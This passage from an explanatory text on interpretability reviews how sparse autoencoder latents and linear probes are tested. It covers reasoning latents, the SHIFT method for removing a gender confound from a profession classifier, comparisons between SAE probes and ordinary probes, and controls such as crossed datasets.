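For each latent, Ma and colleagues then found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts and put them into the ordinary texts. They added a few at the start, scattered a few throughout, replaced random words with them, or inserted them with their usual context. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

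This range includes small effects, with d as low as 0.2. The share with a large effect (d of at least 0.8) was between 23% and 66% in the main experiments. Each latent was scored by its strongest result across all the ways of inserting words, which makes a small effect more likely to appear by chance. The evidence that particular words activate the latents is therefore strong for many candidates but weaker for others.

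Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent might detect and wrote two kinds of test text:

- texts without reasoning that had the proposed pattern, which counted against the latent if they raised it above half its previous maximum
- paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning, which counted against it if the latent stayed below a tenth of that maximum

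Gemini had up to ten rounds to find at least three examples of each kind, then classified the latent using all the evidence. Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

The texts without reasoning are conflict cells, since they contain the wording but not the target. They show that these latents do not respond only to reasoning. The paraphrases are harder to interpret, because a latent for a general concept can also be inactive when a more specific latent activates instead, as the "starts with S" latent was on "short". Searching for counterexamples for up to ten rounds is also a strict test. No latent passed it, but that result is hard to judge without knowing how a latent for an undisputed concept would do under the same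 procedure. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could still be spread over many latents, or a latent could mix reasoning with its typical wording.

They also strengthened three of the latents in Gemma-3-12B while it answered difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. These drops don't show that the latents take part in reasoning, because a large change along an unrelated direction might do similar damage.

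### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If researchers can tell what latents stand for, they may be able to use them to remove a confound. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a method for this called SHIFT, short for "Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming". It has three steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect a classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
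3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero and, if necessary, train the classifier further.

The test of SHIFT used biographies of nurses and professors from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. A linear probe trained on these data was 63% accurate on balanced test data, where gender and profession were unrelated. After SHIFT and further training, it reached 93%, the same as a probe trained on balanced data.

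SHIFT can separate aliased features, which no analysis of the dataset alone can do, because it uses information from outside the dataset. The SAE was trained on other text, in which gender and profession often vary separately, and the person who inspected the latents knew that gender should not count. The method can therefore succeed only if the SAE's training data contain enough texts in which the two features vary separately.

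A later analysis found that this was an easy test, because much of the gender information came from individual words. Marks and colleagues had removed 55 latents, ten of them in the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined information from different tokens. The table shows accuracy without further training. The "worst cell" is the combination of gender and profession on which the probe was least accurate.

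| Latents removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

The ten embedding latents therefore produced most of the improvement by themselves, and they helped the worst cell much more than the other 45 did. An SAE wasn't necessary. When the analysts deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the first layer, it was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate in the worst cell. At the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, the same approach was 86.5% accurate overall.

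The Bias in Bios result shows that SHIFT can remove a confound that depends on a few recognisable words. It is weak evidence about confounds that a network has to compute, such as compliance in a lie detector, because deleting words can't remove those. Later studies tested similar methods on harder datasets and got promising results, but their settings were still fairly artificial.

### Latents compared with ordinary probes

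Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes trained on SAE latents on 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, that used the model's activations directly.

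The researchers picked the best method for each task using separate validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the SAE probes included. Comparing the best test scores would have favored the side with more variants, because some variants do well by luck. Adding the SAE probes did not improve the average test AUC, whether training data were plentiful or scarce and whether the classes were balanced or unbalanced. SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. The SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

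SAE probes can look better than they are when the baseline is weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value over all tokens instead of its value at the last token, the SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets tested. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When these could also combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes outperformed them on 8.7% of the datasets.

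Latents did help expose confounds. In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text, a single latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often with a space. A probe on the last token could use this difference without detecting anything about writing style.

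Another latent revealed labelling errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. The models also make mistakes, so 25% is only an estimate of the error rate.

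Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary probes could expose both problems. They ran the logistic regression for AI writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The ordinary probe for grammar also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. A researcher can therefore find an ordinary probe's confound by running the probe on enough unrelated text and looking at what activates it.

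In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, say the latents were still considerably easier to use because public websites already offer descriptions and examples for many of them. They also expect ordinary probes would miss some confounds. A probe gives each token a single score, so its highest-scoring tokens may show only the strongest feature it uses, while a list of latents can also show the second and third.

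### What a failed latent leaves open

Suppose no single latent predicts the target well. The network may still represent it, for several reasons:

- The SAE may have split the concept. If each of ten latents responds to a different tenth of the positive texts and never to a negative one, each has an AUC of only 0.55, but their sum has an AUC of 1.
- More specific latents may have absorbed it, leaving the general latent inactive on some positive texts.
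- The SAE may have lost it in the reconstruction. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, one type of SAE captured only about 78% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. A low-variance feature, like the hard one in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, could lie entirely in the missing part.
- The concept may be clearer at another layer.

The latent's name may also be too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher who knew it only as the "living room" latent might conclude that the model does not represent the phrase in French.

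To narrow down the cause, the researcher can train separate linear probes on the original activations, the SAE's reconstruction, and the difference between the two. If the probes succeed on the original activations and the difference but fail on the reconstruction, the SAE has lost the information. If the probe on the reconstruction succeeds although no single latent predicts the concept, the concept is probably spread over several latents. If even the probe on the original activations fails, the SAE is not the cause, and the explanations for any null probing result apply.

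Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for every task because the ordinary methods did best there on average. A reader of the blog post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose such a comparison. If the model represents the target clearly only at another layer, no small set of latents at layer 20 will capture it, but an ordinary probe can still do fairly well by combining many features that are weakly correlated with the target. A fairer test would let each method use several layers. Someone replied that this was right in principle but that they expected it to make little difference.

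Some of the ordinary probes' advantage could also come from confounds. If a probe gets a higher AUC by combining correlated features, that is not evidence that it reads the target better. Confounds may not explain the whole advantage, because an SAE probe with 128 latents can also combine correlated features, and ordinary probes often did better than SAE probes on the eight tasks with altered test texts, where some of those correlations should have changed. But the alterations mostly changed the language, names or sentence form, so confounds that survived them could still have helped the ordinary probes.

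### Which designs and controls carry over

Researchers can test latents with the same crossed datasets as probes. Suppose a latent's direction mixes praise and exclamation marks in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and its encoder uses the same direction. On the earlier scale, where both features have length 1, the latent's average activation would be about 1.25 for praise with exclamation marks, 0.96 for praise alone, 0.29 for exclamation marks alone and 0 for neither. The texts that activate it most would mostly contain both features, so they would leave the cause unclear. The four averages show that the latent responds mainly to praise and partly to punctuation.

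The researcher should also use crossed data to choose the latents. In the search for reasoning latents, the researcher would collect texts with and without reasoning from each source and on each subject, and include the typical phrases equally often in both. To detect absorption, the researcher can divide the positive texts by topic or key word and check for groups in which the latent is inactive, since an average over all positive texts could hide them.

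Choosing among thousands of latents requires separate test data. An SAE in the study by Ma and colleagues had 16,384 latents. If that many independent scores carried no information about the labels, the best one would still have an AUC of about 0.73 by chance on 100 texts split evenly between two labels. Real latents are not independent, and they are usually inactive on most texts, so the figure will differ, but the chosen latent's AUC will be too high on the texts used to choose it. Researchers can measure this bias by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search.

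Surface baselines and untrained networks serve the same purpose for latents as for probes. A planted feature is less informative, because an existing SAE has no latent for a new random direction. The researcher would have to add that direction to the activations before training the SAE. A known concept of similar strength and frequency is a more practical positive control.
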